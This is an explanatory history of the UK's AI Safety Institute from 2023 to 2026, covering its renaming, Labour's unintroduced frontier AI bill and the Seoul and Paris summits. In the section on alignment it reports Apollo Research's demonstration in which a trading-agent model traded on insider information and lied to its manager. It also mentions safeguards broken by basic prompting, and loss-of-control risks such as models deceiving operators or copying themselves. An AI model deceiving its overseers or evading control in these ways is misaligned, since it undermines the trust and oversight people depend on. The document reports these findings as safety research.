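# The UK's postponed frontier AI law and the renaming of its AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2026

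## The institute and the voluntary system before Labour took office, 2023 to mid-2024

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government's research and testing body for advanced artificial intelligence. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a name it kept until February 2025. Its staff test the most powerful AI models for dangerous abilities and weak protections, often before release, but no UK law requires companies to allow this. Labour promised binding rules for the companies that develop these models in its 2024 manifesto and took office that July, but had not introduced a bill by December 2026.

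### Frontier AI and the reasons for testing it

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so a model that qualifies one year may no longer qualify the next.

Developers do not always know what such a model can do until they test it, as the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) acknowledged. In 2023 companies did most of this testing themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding document. It added that only governments could run tests that draw on secret national security knowledge. Sunak later said in The Star's *Inside the British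 lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

The pace of change was another reason. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that it had put 101 microbiology questions to language models dating from 2021 to 2023, and that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over that period.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Early safeguards were weak. Working with the company Faculty AI, AISI found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

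Alignment is the separate problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. In 2024 the UK government used a slightly wider definition that included human values as well as intentions. A demonstration by Apollo Research, a partner of AISI, shows why good safeguards would not solve this problem. Apollo set up a language model as a trading agent for a fictional company, made it aware that insider trading was illegal, put it under pressure over the company's losses and then gave it an inside tip. Without being asked to do harm, the model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager about it afterwards. AISI cautioned that this was one simulated example and did not show how often models would behave this way in real use.

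### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as a taskforce, which Sunak and his technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It was called the Foundation Model Taskforce and later the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Sunak announced on 26 October that it would become a permanent institute. On 2 November, Michelle Donelan, by then technology secretary, sent the institute's remit to a House of Lords committee. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described the change as a move to "a more permanent structure".

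That was the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through either deliberate misuse or a failure to keep a system aligned with human intent. They did not agree on any particular law, and accepted that national approaches might differ.

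The taskforce's researchers became the core of the new institute, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on. The taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability, remained with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

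Ministers gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The founding document contains four priorities for evaluation:

- abilities that could help criminals or other hostile users, for example in cyber-attacks or in biology and chemistry
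- effects on society
- the strength of safeguards and the security of the systems themselves
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or to copy itself

Effects on society covered psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions. Both safety and security were within the remit. Ministers defined safety as understanding and preventing all kinds of harm from AI, accidental or deliberate, to individuals or to the whole world. They defined security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack.

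In an early experiment on societal impacts, AISI's researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, playing a friend, recommend careers to them. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. AISI chose careers because researchers could measure the cost of the bias in earnings. It appointed Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, to lead its societal impacts work. The subject matter of that work was already shifting before the institute changed its name. The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after the Seoul summit of May 2024, reported that the societal impacts team had taken on criminal misuse and "social destabilisation".

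AISI was legally part of DSIT; it now belongs to the Cabinet Office, according to the AI Security Institute's official page. It is not a regulator, and no Act of Parliament had established it or set its powers. Ministers had created it by their own decision, and later ministers could redirect, rename or close it in the same way.

### How voluntary access works

AISI cannot test every model, so its staff prioritise those they estimate are most likely to have harmful abilities, based on how much computing power went into training and how widely available the model will be. They can test public models without special access, as they did with several in April 2024 for the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), but they need the company's agreement to test models that are not public.

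Staff design the tests, decide how to score them and draft the report's structure before they get access to a model, because the time between access and release may be short. They give each company and each exercise a code name to protect commercial secrets.

How much testers can learn depends heavily on the access the company chooses to grant. AISI wants the version that customers will use and also a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Without the second, testers may learn only that the model refuses, and not what it could do if someone got round the refusal. AISI also wants to train the model further itself, and to talk to the company's own testers before and during the exercise.

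In 2024, AISI was piloting a plan to test models in tiers. Under the plan, automated question sets and tasks come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show signs of a marked increase in a dangerous ability, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand and devising new attacks. If that turns up something serious, specialists spend several weeks red-teaming the model, trying to draw out harmful behaviour or defeat the safeguards. AISI may also run an "uplift" study at this stage, to compare how people perform a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

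AISI reports its findings to the company, ideally before the model is released, and the company may strengthen its safeguards in response or do nothing. AISI does not certify models as safe, takes no responsibility for the decision to release them, and cannot require changes or block a release. It publishes only some of its results, withholding those that are commercially sensitive or bear on national security.

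The companies' commitment to testing was less firm than ministers suggested. In February 2024 the UK government wrote that leading developers had committed at Bletchley to share their most powerful models with governments for testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement from the session, records that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, joined a group of governments, without China, in recognising "the importance of bringing together" the two sides to collaborate on tests. No company undertook in that text to hand over a model before releasing it. Sunak had separately announced a pledge of "priority access" for the taskforce earlier in 2023, and ministers wrote in the institute's founding document that they would seek the same for the institute.

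The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, relayed reporting by Politico that in the first months only London-based Google DeepMind had shared models with the AI Safety Institute (AISI) before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. This is compatible with AISI's announcement in February 2024 that pre-release testing had begun, since access to one company's models would have been enough to begin. Access later widened, and after the Seoul summit AISI reported "several" pre-release tests. If Politico was right, the other three companies faced no legal penalty for not sharing their models early on.

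### Existing regulators first, binding duties later

The Conservatives chose this arrangement in their white paper of March 2023, which set out five principles on matters such as safety, transparency, fairness and accountability. It left existing regulators to apply them in their own areas, such as data protection and competition. The Conservatives reasoned that the risk from an AI system depends mostly on what people use it for. In February 2024 the government added £10 million to build up the regulators' expertise and asked some of them to publish their plans by the end of April.

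In the same paper, ministers conceded that frontier AI fitted this scheme badly. No single regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model, and one flaw in it can cause harm in both hospitals and recruitment. The law also tends to place liability on the last firm in the supply chain. Ministers gave the hypothetical example of an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool built by a second company on a third company's biased model. The accountancy firm would probably be liable for the discrimination, even though it was the least able to prevent it.

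The government set out a case for binding duties on the small number of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The rules would apply to a company based on the computing power used to train its model and the model's scores on tests of risky abilities. The company's duties might include risk management, corporate governance standards and openness about training data. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024) reported that this was the first time the government had recognised that voluntary commitments might not always be enough.

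Ministers were in no hurry, however, and expected every country to need legislation only "once understanding of risk has matured". The government would consider binding measures only if existing protections were no longer adequate, it concluded that existing legal powers could not deal with the problem, and it doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures effectively. It would also need a targeted way to reduce the risk, and confidence that a law would reduce it significantly without "unduly dampening innovation and competition".

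These conditions are hard to meet and somewhat circular, because much of the evidence that voluntary measures were failing would have to come from AISI, which saw unreleased models only when those measures were working. Still, the Conservatives accepted in the paper that such a law would eventually be necessary, and committed to publishing an update on the proposed duties by the end of 2024. By the election, the two main parties disagreed more about when to legislate than about whether to.

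### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the UK co-hosted with South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the last product of the Conservative approach. The signatories included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework would set out the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and how the company would stay below it. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that in the extreme case the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

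The Seoul commitments went well beyond Bletchley, where the companies had named no point at which they would stop. But each company would set its own threshold and judge for itself whether it had crossed it. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies committed to internal and external red-teaming for severe threats, but did not say which outsiders would do it. They would consider the results of evaluations by independent bodies or governments "as appropriate". The provisions on governments favour a company's "home government", that of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that is the United States. AISI could take part as an independent evaluator, or as a body the US government considered suitable, but the companies made no commitment that named it.

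On 22 May, twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement agreeing to work on shared thresholds of their own, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the UK-commissioned international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' promises. He added, in the UK government's press release, that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

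### How a UK government bill comes about

Turning voluntary promises into legal duties would take an Act of Parliament, and a government bill must go through several stages to become one. The process may start with a promise in a manifesto, the programme a party publishes before an election, but such a promise has no legal force and reserves no time in Parliament.

Once a party is in office, the department responsible for a bill has to bid for a place in the programme for a session of Parliament, which usually lasts about a year. A Cabinet committee weighs the bids and receives about twice as many as there are places, according to the UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025). Until the committee has agreed to a bill, ministers are not supposed to promise it for the coming session. The approved wording is that they will legislate "when parliamentary time allows".

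The King's Speech, which the government writes and the monarch reads out, opens a session of Parliament and lists the bills planned for it. The Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King’s Speech?* notes that a government can introduce other bills later.

A department normally publishes its proposals, invites responses and agrees the policy with the rest of the Cabinet before specialist lawyers draft the bill. The government may then publish a draft bill so that a parliamentary committee can examine it and suggest changes. The bill is introduced at its first reading in either House. If no draft was published, this is when the public first sees the full text, as the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament* explains. A government can therefore promise a bill and work on it for years without publishing any of the text.

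A bill must be introduced before MPs and peers can debate its principles, go through it line by line and vote. Both Houses must agree the same text before Royal Assent makes it law. This can take a few days for an emergency bill and as much as a year for a large one, according to the UK government's *Legislative process*. Most provisions take effect later, commonly two months after Royal Assent or on a date ministers choose.

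## The promise of binding rules and the first missed dates, July 2024 to January 2025

When Labour won the election of 4 July 2024, its promise of a frontier AI law had reached only the first of these stages. The manifesto sentence, which the trade magazine Computer Weekly printed in full, committed the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" to make the development and use of AI models safe. It also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. It set no date and listed no duties.

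Peter Kyle, who spoke for Labour on technology in opposition and became technology secretary in July, had given more detail, but his proposals varied. While Sunak was still prime minister, Kyle proposed that companies should report any plan to train a model beyond a certain level of capability, test it under independent oversight and protect it with strong information security. In February 2024 he described a statutory code that would oblige companies to share their test results, according to *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* by the law firm Bird & Bird. Such a code would not have let the government test the models itself. By June, at London Tech Week, he was talking about the existing voluntary code, according to *The King’s Speech and the AI Bill* by another law firm, Harbottle & Lewis. "We would put it on a statutory footing", he said, as PoliticsHome's *Labour must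 deliver its promised AI bill* quoted a year later.

### The wording of the King's Speech

On 17 July 2024 Charles III read out the programme of the new prime minister, Keir Starmer. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models.

This commits a government to much less than a named bill. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the official text, gives the titles of planned bills in square brackets after the passages that announce them, but there is no title after the line on AI. The accompanying briefing notes do not list an AI bill either, which the law firm Taylor Wessing found odd in *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024). Bird & Bird's lawyers pointed out that neither the speech nor the notes contained any hint of what the requirements would be.

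If the bill had been given a title, Parliament would have known that it had a place in that session's programme, and MPs could have asked what had become of it. "Seek to establish" committed ministers only to an attempt, and "appropriate" left them to decide what the law should contain. The government could have studied the options for five years without breaking this promise.

Reporters noticed this on the day. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the speech contained more than 35 new bills but that ministers had "stopped short of proposing any specific laws" on AI. UKTN's *King's Speech UK AI legislation plans explained* (2024) also reported no firm commitment to a bill, but described a path to legislation and a break with the Conservatives' policy of waiting. That assessment is fair up to a point. The Conservatives had accepted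 that a law would eventually be necessary, and Labour had now put the intention into its formal programme.

### Reports that ministers dropped a bill

Many people had expected more. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *King's Speech* (2024) that ministers had "unexpectedly omitted" the AI measures from their legislative agenda. The journalist Nover wrote in *From Sunak to Starmer* that Starmer had been about to introduce an AI bill and pulled it at the last minute for undisclosed reasons. The technology policy analyst Horten (2024) also wrote, in *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?*, that the bill had disappeared without warning. Neither Nover nor Horten cites anyone in government. The King's Speech mentioned legislation with no bill attached, which is consistent with a late removal but also with ministers never having secured a place for the bill.

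Nover quotes an unnamed technology executive who told the Financial Times they suspected ministers "didn't want to upset their growth narrative". Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, suggested that each department can get only so many bills into a session and that AI was a lower priority. Horten thought ministers might have realised how long a complicated bill would take to draft.

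Kyle's evidence to Parliament lends some support to Reiners. On his first day in office he received a classified briefing on the country's cyber security, and within a couple of days he had asked the Leader of the House of Commons, who manages the government's business there, for an additional bill on the subject. The King's Speech included that bill and another on data, so Kyle's department had two bills in the programme, one of them requested late. He did not say that either had displaced the AI bill, and ministers with limited room for bills might also have been glad to avoid a quarrel with the technology companies.

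### What the bill was meant to do

No text of the bill is public, but Kyle described it several times that autumn, most clearly at a House of Lords Science and Technology Committee hearing on 5 November, transcribed as *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He told the peers that he would introduce legislation to "do two things": put the voluntary code for frontier AI companies into law, and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

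The bill would have covered very few companies. Kyle described the code's signatories as the American frontier laboratories and Google DeepMind in London. He did not say how the law would identify them, although the Conservatives had already suggested using computing power and test scores. The Seoul signatories also included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, and it is unclear whether Kyle's "handful" included them. According to Computing, a trade publication, he assured technology firms that this would not be a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which everybody adds an extra provision.

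He also wanted to keep the uses of AI out of the bill. On 3 December he told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a law which tried to name every possible use would get "bogged down" (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). Existing regulators would be responsible for a product once it was on the market, and he had asked all of them to assess how AI would affect their sectors. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, was not satisfied. She said that in health care one regulator approves a medical device and another inspects the hospital that uses it, and problems can be missed at the handover. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, suggested that Kyle reply in writing.

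Kyle's statements are hardest to reconcile on testing. He told the Lords committee that there would be "a compulsion for pre-release of the models for testing". Four weeks later he told MPs, "I am not changing the voluntary code itself", and said he was merely giving it legal force. He stressed this because it mattered to "the sector, which might be listening". In *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*, Hersey (2024) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing.

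Both statements could be true only if the companies had already promised to hand over their models, but their published commitments contained no such promise. In a correction he requested to the Commons transcript, Kyle explained that "the voluntary code" meant the commitments agreed at the AI safety summits. Those went no further than recognising the importance of joint testing and considering outside evaluations "as appropriate". If Parliament had copied those words into an Act, a company could have obeyed the law without giving AISI any unreleased models. Compulsory testing would have required a new duty, and therefore a stricter rule. Kyle may have been thinking of private agreements between AISI and the companies, but he referred MPs to the summits.

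Kyle also left open which institute would receive the models. He told the Lords that companies would submit them to "the relevant safety institute", which need not have meant AISI, since most of these companies were American and the United States had its own safety institute. Later accounts are more definite than Kyle was. For example, *UK AI bill loading considerations for general counsel*, a guide from the legal publisher Chambers, says the planned bill would have required companies to submit their models to AISI.

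Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked Kyle whether AISI or some international body would have "teeth to step in" if it found a model unsafe. Kyle replied that the risks were serious, that he was putting AISI on a statutory footing and that countries had to set standards together. He did not mention a power to block a model, demand changes to it or fine its developer. A duty to submit to testing would still have been useful without those powers, because giving AISI access to models was voluntary.

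Kyle was more definite about AISI's independence. He said Parliament would write the institute's long-term objectives into the Act, and that the institute would not have "games played with it by any Minister of the day, including me". Of the provisions he described, this one was the most relevant to what happened to AISI in February 2025.

Kyle described both main provisions in public, so very little of this depends on anonymous sources, though some of the background comes from press reports. According to Horten, the Financial Times reported that Kyle and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, discussed the bill with Google, Microsoft and Apple at the end of July, and that it would concentrate on generative AI, which produces text and images. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, stated in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that the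 government was drafting a bill, but it relied on media reports for the contents.

### Dates for a bill, then for a consultation

The first date came from the Financial Times, which reported after the July meeting that the government planned to have a bill ready by the end of 2024.

Kyle himself spoke about timing on 6 November, the day after the US presidential election, at a Financial Times conference on AI. He called the voluntary agreement on testing "a good code" that was working, and said the bill would make such agreements legally binding. Accounts of his timetable differ. Slashdot headlined its extract from the newspaper's report *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, but in the extract Kyle promises only to present the bill "in the current parliament". Tech Monitor, a business technology site, reported that he would do so in the current parliamentary session.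 A parliament can last five years, much longer than a session, so Kyle had promised a bill either fairly soon or at some point before the summer of 2029.

At the Commons hearing in December, Onwurah asked Kyle what MPs should hold him to account for in six months. He named the direction of research funding, the digital reform of government departments and better online services for citizens. He did not mention the AI bill in that answer, though he defended it with some force later in the hearing.

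The year ended without a bill, a draft or a consultation paper. On 10 January 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence*, ministers replied to a report by the Commons committee. They agreed that the country needed a law specifically on AI and, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, promised to publish a consultation on their proposals "shortly". Under the timetable reported in the summer, a bill should have been finished by then, but ministers were now promising a consultation, which normally comes before drafting.

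The January reply also made the purpose of giving AISI a statutory footing less clear. According to A&O Shearman, ministers said this would strengthen AISI's role in leading voluntary collaboration with developers. That is hard to reconcile with compulsory testing, unless another body was to enforce the duties on companies.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Nine days after the King's Speech, Kyle had also asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to work out how AI could "drive economic growth" and improve public services, according to the UK government's *AI expert to lead Action Plan*. The government published Clifford's report, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, on 13 January 2025.

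Clifford wanted the UK to build the foundations for AI, use the technology much more widely and have leading AI companies of its own. He recommended increasing the state's computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, creating "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get power and planning permission more easily, and opening public data sets to researchers. One of his principles was to "be on the side of innovators". He also wrote that the UK should be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI", the companies that Kyle intended to regulate with the promised law.

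Clifford's plan counted AISI and a "proportionate, flexible regulatory approach" among the country's existing strengths. It recommended that the government continue to support AISI and expand its research on model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience, but did not ask for a frontier AI law in that recommendation. Clifford also called for more money and expertise for existing regulators, a requirement that they report each year on how they had enabled innovation, and rules on the use of copyright material in AI training that were at least as competitive as the EU's.

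In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published the same day, the government accepted the recommendation on AISI and added, on its own initiative, that it would consult on legislation and intended to make AISI a statutory body. The entry gave a delivery date of spring 2025, but it also covered AISI's future funding, so it is unclear which of these promises the date applied to. Elsewhere in the response, ministers wrote only that they would "set out" their approach to AI regulation.

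The reasons for the law had changed too. In its manifesto, Labour had presented the law as a way to make AI models safe. On 21 November a minister told the House of Lords that people would not adopt AI unless they trusted it, and that the government had therefore committed to binding requirements (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). In its January response, the government said the legislation would "provide regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" and protect the public from the critical risks of the next generation of models. Starmer mentioned safety once in his foreword, as an existing UK strength, and did not mention the law.

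Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK’s AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". That shift had begun earlier. Growth was the purpose of Clifford's commission in July, and in November Kyle told peers that government departments would be judged by how far they drove growth. In January, growth became the main reason for AI policy as a whole, and ministers began to justify the safety law by what it would do for the economy.

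The government had not withdrawn the promise. Two days after the plan appeared, the junior technology minister Feryal Clark repeated the manifesto commitment in a written answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 3 February, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government again promised "highly targeted legislation" that would build on the Seoul commitments and strengthen the AI Safety Institute. The consultation did not appear that spring, and City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* still reported no sign of one more than a year after Labour took office.

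## Paris, Munich and the new name, February 2025

On 3 February 2025 ministers were still promising a law that would strengthen the AI Safety Institute. The UK then declined to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, where the US vice-president told other governments that they would not win the future by fretting about safety. On 14 February Peter Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

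### The Paris declaration

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February as the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but President Emmanuel Macron wanted a different kind of meeting. The British had capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries and kept to safety. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, and Macron talked mainly about innovation and investment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

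The leaders' declaration, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had the same priorities. The signatories wanted to give poorer countries better access to AI, stop the market from becoming too concentrated and make the technology environmentally sustainable. Nine countries launched a platform for "public interest" AI. Other projects would track how much energy AI uses and how it affects jobs.

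One short paragraph of the statement covered safety. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or manipulated information. They did not mention biological weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control over AI systems. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported for MLex that 58 countries, including China, signed the statement, as did the European Union and the African Union. The United States and the UK did not sign.

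### Britain's reasons for not signing

At first Downing Street would not explain what was wrong with the declaration. It said it had not "been able to agree all parts" of the text and would sign only what was in the national interest, according to OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A spokesman later said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). He denied any connection with the American refusal, saying "This isn't about the US."

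Ministers continued to give this explanation. Lord Vallance repeated it in a written answer on 26 February (reproduced on Parallel Parliament), as did Twycross (2025), a culture minister, in a July letter to another peer. Feryal Clark added in an answer on 7 March (also on Parallel Parliament) that the UK had "worked hard" to get suitable wording into the declaration but had not succeeded. She did not quote the wording, so her answer does not show how far apart the two sides were.

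The complaint about national security is reasonably accurate, since the declaration left the subject out. The signatories had an excuse, because they had limited the text to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits. But that limit did not exclude criminal misuse, such as using a chatbot to plan an attack, and the governments at Bletchley had warned about deliberate misuse.

The complaint about governance is weaker. The Paris text was vague. Its signatories reaffirmed plans for a United Nations dialogue and a scientific panel, and took on no enforceable duties. But the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK had been proud of, had not committed anybody to a particular law either. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, said it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly"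 the government disagreed with.

The UK's stated reasons for not signing could have come from sincere concern about catastrophic risks or mainly from a wish to stay close to Washington. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on those risks, had urged countries not to sign because it thought the text vague and unambitious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Figueiredo and Hersey noted speculation on the day that staying close to Washington was the real motive.

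The US and the UK seem to have refused to sign for different reasons. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The UK signed separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, so the environmental passages were probably not why it refused.

Reactions in the UK to the refusal were mixed. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, told the BBC that it could undercut the UK's "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. Tim Flagg, who runs the trade body UKAI, cautiously welcomed the decision. He thought environmental promises had to be balanced against the industry's growing need for energy, and he wanted to keep "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Downing Street had made neither of Flagg's arguments, and had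 expressly denied that the decision was about the United States.

### Vance's speech

JD Vance addressed the summit on 11 February, the day of the refusals, in his first speech abroad as US vice-president. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Vance, 2025, *Remarks*).

He made four main points. The Trump administration would keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and make the United States other countries' preferred partner. It believed excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. It would keep American AI free from "ideological bias" and not let it be used for censorship. It would also put workers first, because it believed AI would make people more productive rather than replace them. He said the AI future would be won by building power stations and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing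 about safety".

Most awkwardly for the UK, Vance said he was troubled by reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws on US tech companies", and warned that America "cannot and will not accept that". His examples were two EU laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the General Data Protection Regulation on personal data. He did not name the British bill, but it would have applied almost entirely to the firms he was defending, because Google DeepMind has an American owner and the other companies Kyle meant to regulate were American.

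Vance also argued that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or protect the company from its competitors. This is a fair question about laws that impose costs on every company, because compliance is a heavier burden for a start-up than for a giant. It is a much weaker objection to the law Labour had described, which would have applied only to the handful of companies at the frontier. Under that law, the concern would apply mainly to a new company about to join that handful.

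He did acknowledge some dangers, promising to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to work with allies to keep adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threatened their people. That left foreign governments plenty of room to work with Washington on AI risks if they described the work as security.

### What Kyle announced in Munich

Three days later, Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. Four official texts explain the change, and some of the differences in their wording matter. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, both date from 14 February. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, and ministers made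 a written statement in both Houses under the heading AI Security Institute.

| Text | Bias and freedom of speech | Danger from the models themselves | Whether the work was changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government press release, 14 February | The institute "will not focus on" them | Not mentioned | The work "won't change", but this is a "reset" |
| Kyle's speech, 14 February | Staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" | Losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" | The name now fits what people would expect |
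| Kyle's letter, 24 February | The institute "will not focus on" them; DSIT handles them elsewhere | A possibility that "we cannot afford to ignore" | The name "better reflects" the institute's focus |
| AI Security Institute statement, 24 February | The work "doesn't centre on" them | As in the letter; the institute will be "critical" here | These are the priorities staff "have always focussed on" |

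Ministers listed several additions to the institute's work:

- a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and study among other things how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse
- a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess "dual-use" scientific abilities, those that could serve both ordinary research and weapons
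- work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) and the wider national security community
- use of the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's technical authority on cyber security
- a "leading role" in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers make them openly available

Some of this work had begun earlier. Kyle wrote in his letter to Onwurah that the institute's scientists already "collaborate closely" with the defence laboratory, and the societal impacts team had taken on criminal misuse the year before. The work on criminal misuse now had its own team and a formal partner in government.

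The instruction to test models from anywhere was a larger change than it looks, because AISI had until then worked most closely with American companies and Google DeepMind. Kyle said in Munich that US companies had taken the lead on security risks but that the institute had to examine all models "regardless of their jurisdiction of origin". Earlier in the speech he had cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly AI could advance. The government would not publish the test results but would share them with allies. In an interview that day, which Brooksl reported for the broadcaster ITN, Kyle said the institute was starting to test models "from around the world".

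### Bias, free speech and "the work won't change"

The exclusion of "bias or freedom of speech" removed only bias from the institute's remit. When ministers founded the institute in 2023, they listed biased outputs and discrimination among the harms it should study, but not freedom of speech. The pairing resembles Vance's third point three days earlier, about ideological bias and censorship. But Vance meant political slant, and his example was an image generator that drew George Washington as a black man. The institute's researchers had measured a different kind of bias, such as a model steering teenagers from poorer families away from diplomacy.

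Kyle told MPs and peers that other parts of his department dealt with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and DSIT's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI safely. Neither is an obvious replacement for AISI, which was in a position to test unreleased frontier models for bias. Kyle did not claim that either would do so.

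The wording in the speech and the written statement is also narrower than that in the press release. A scientist can measure how differently a model treats rich and poor teenagers without "deciding what counts as" discrimination, which is a question for the law and for politicians. Read literally, those two texts would have allowed the careers experiment, whereas the press release and the letter suggest that kind of work would stop. Ministers did not mention privacy, psychological harm or manipulation in any of the four texts. All three had been in the 2023 remit, and their status after the renaming was unclear.

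The government's account of the change was not consistent either. Kyle promised that the work "won't change" in the same press release that announced a "revitalised" institute and a "renewed focus". His department wrote there that national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of the UK's approach to developing AI responsibly. Ten days later, in the AI Security Institute statement, ministers wrote that these would "continue to be a driving principle". The first wording would appeal to an audience that wants a new direction, but the second would be easier to defend to a parliamentary committee that might ask why the minister had changed the institute's direction without consulting it.

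The press release was most misleading about loss of control. DSIT did not mention the subject in it, so anyone who read only the press release could reasonably conclude that the institute had dropped it. In the speech, Kyle included it in the institute's work. He said that staff wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control" and that losing control of advanced systems had to be "avoided at all costs". He cited Bengio's international report, published shortly before the Paris summit, for the view that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He repeated that passage in the letter to Onwurah. The word "alignment" appears in none of the four texts, although alignment research is one of the main ways to reduce the risk of losing control.

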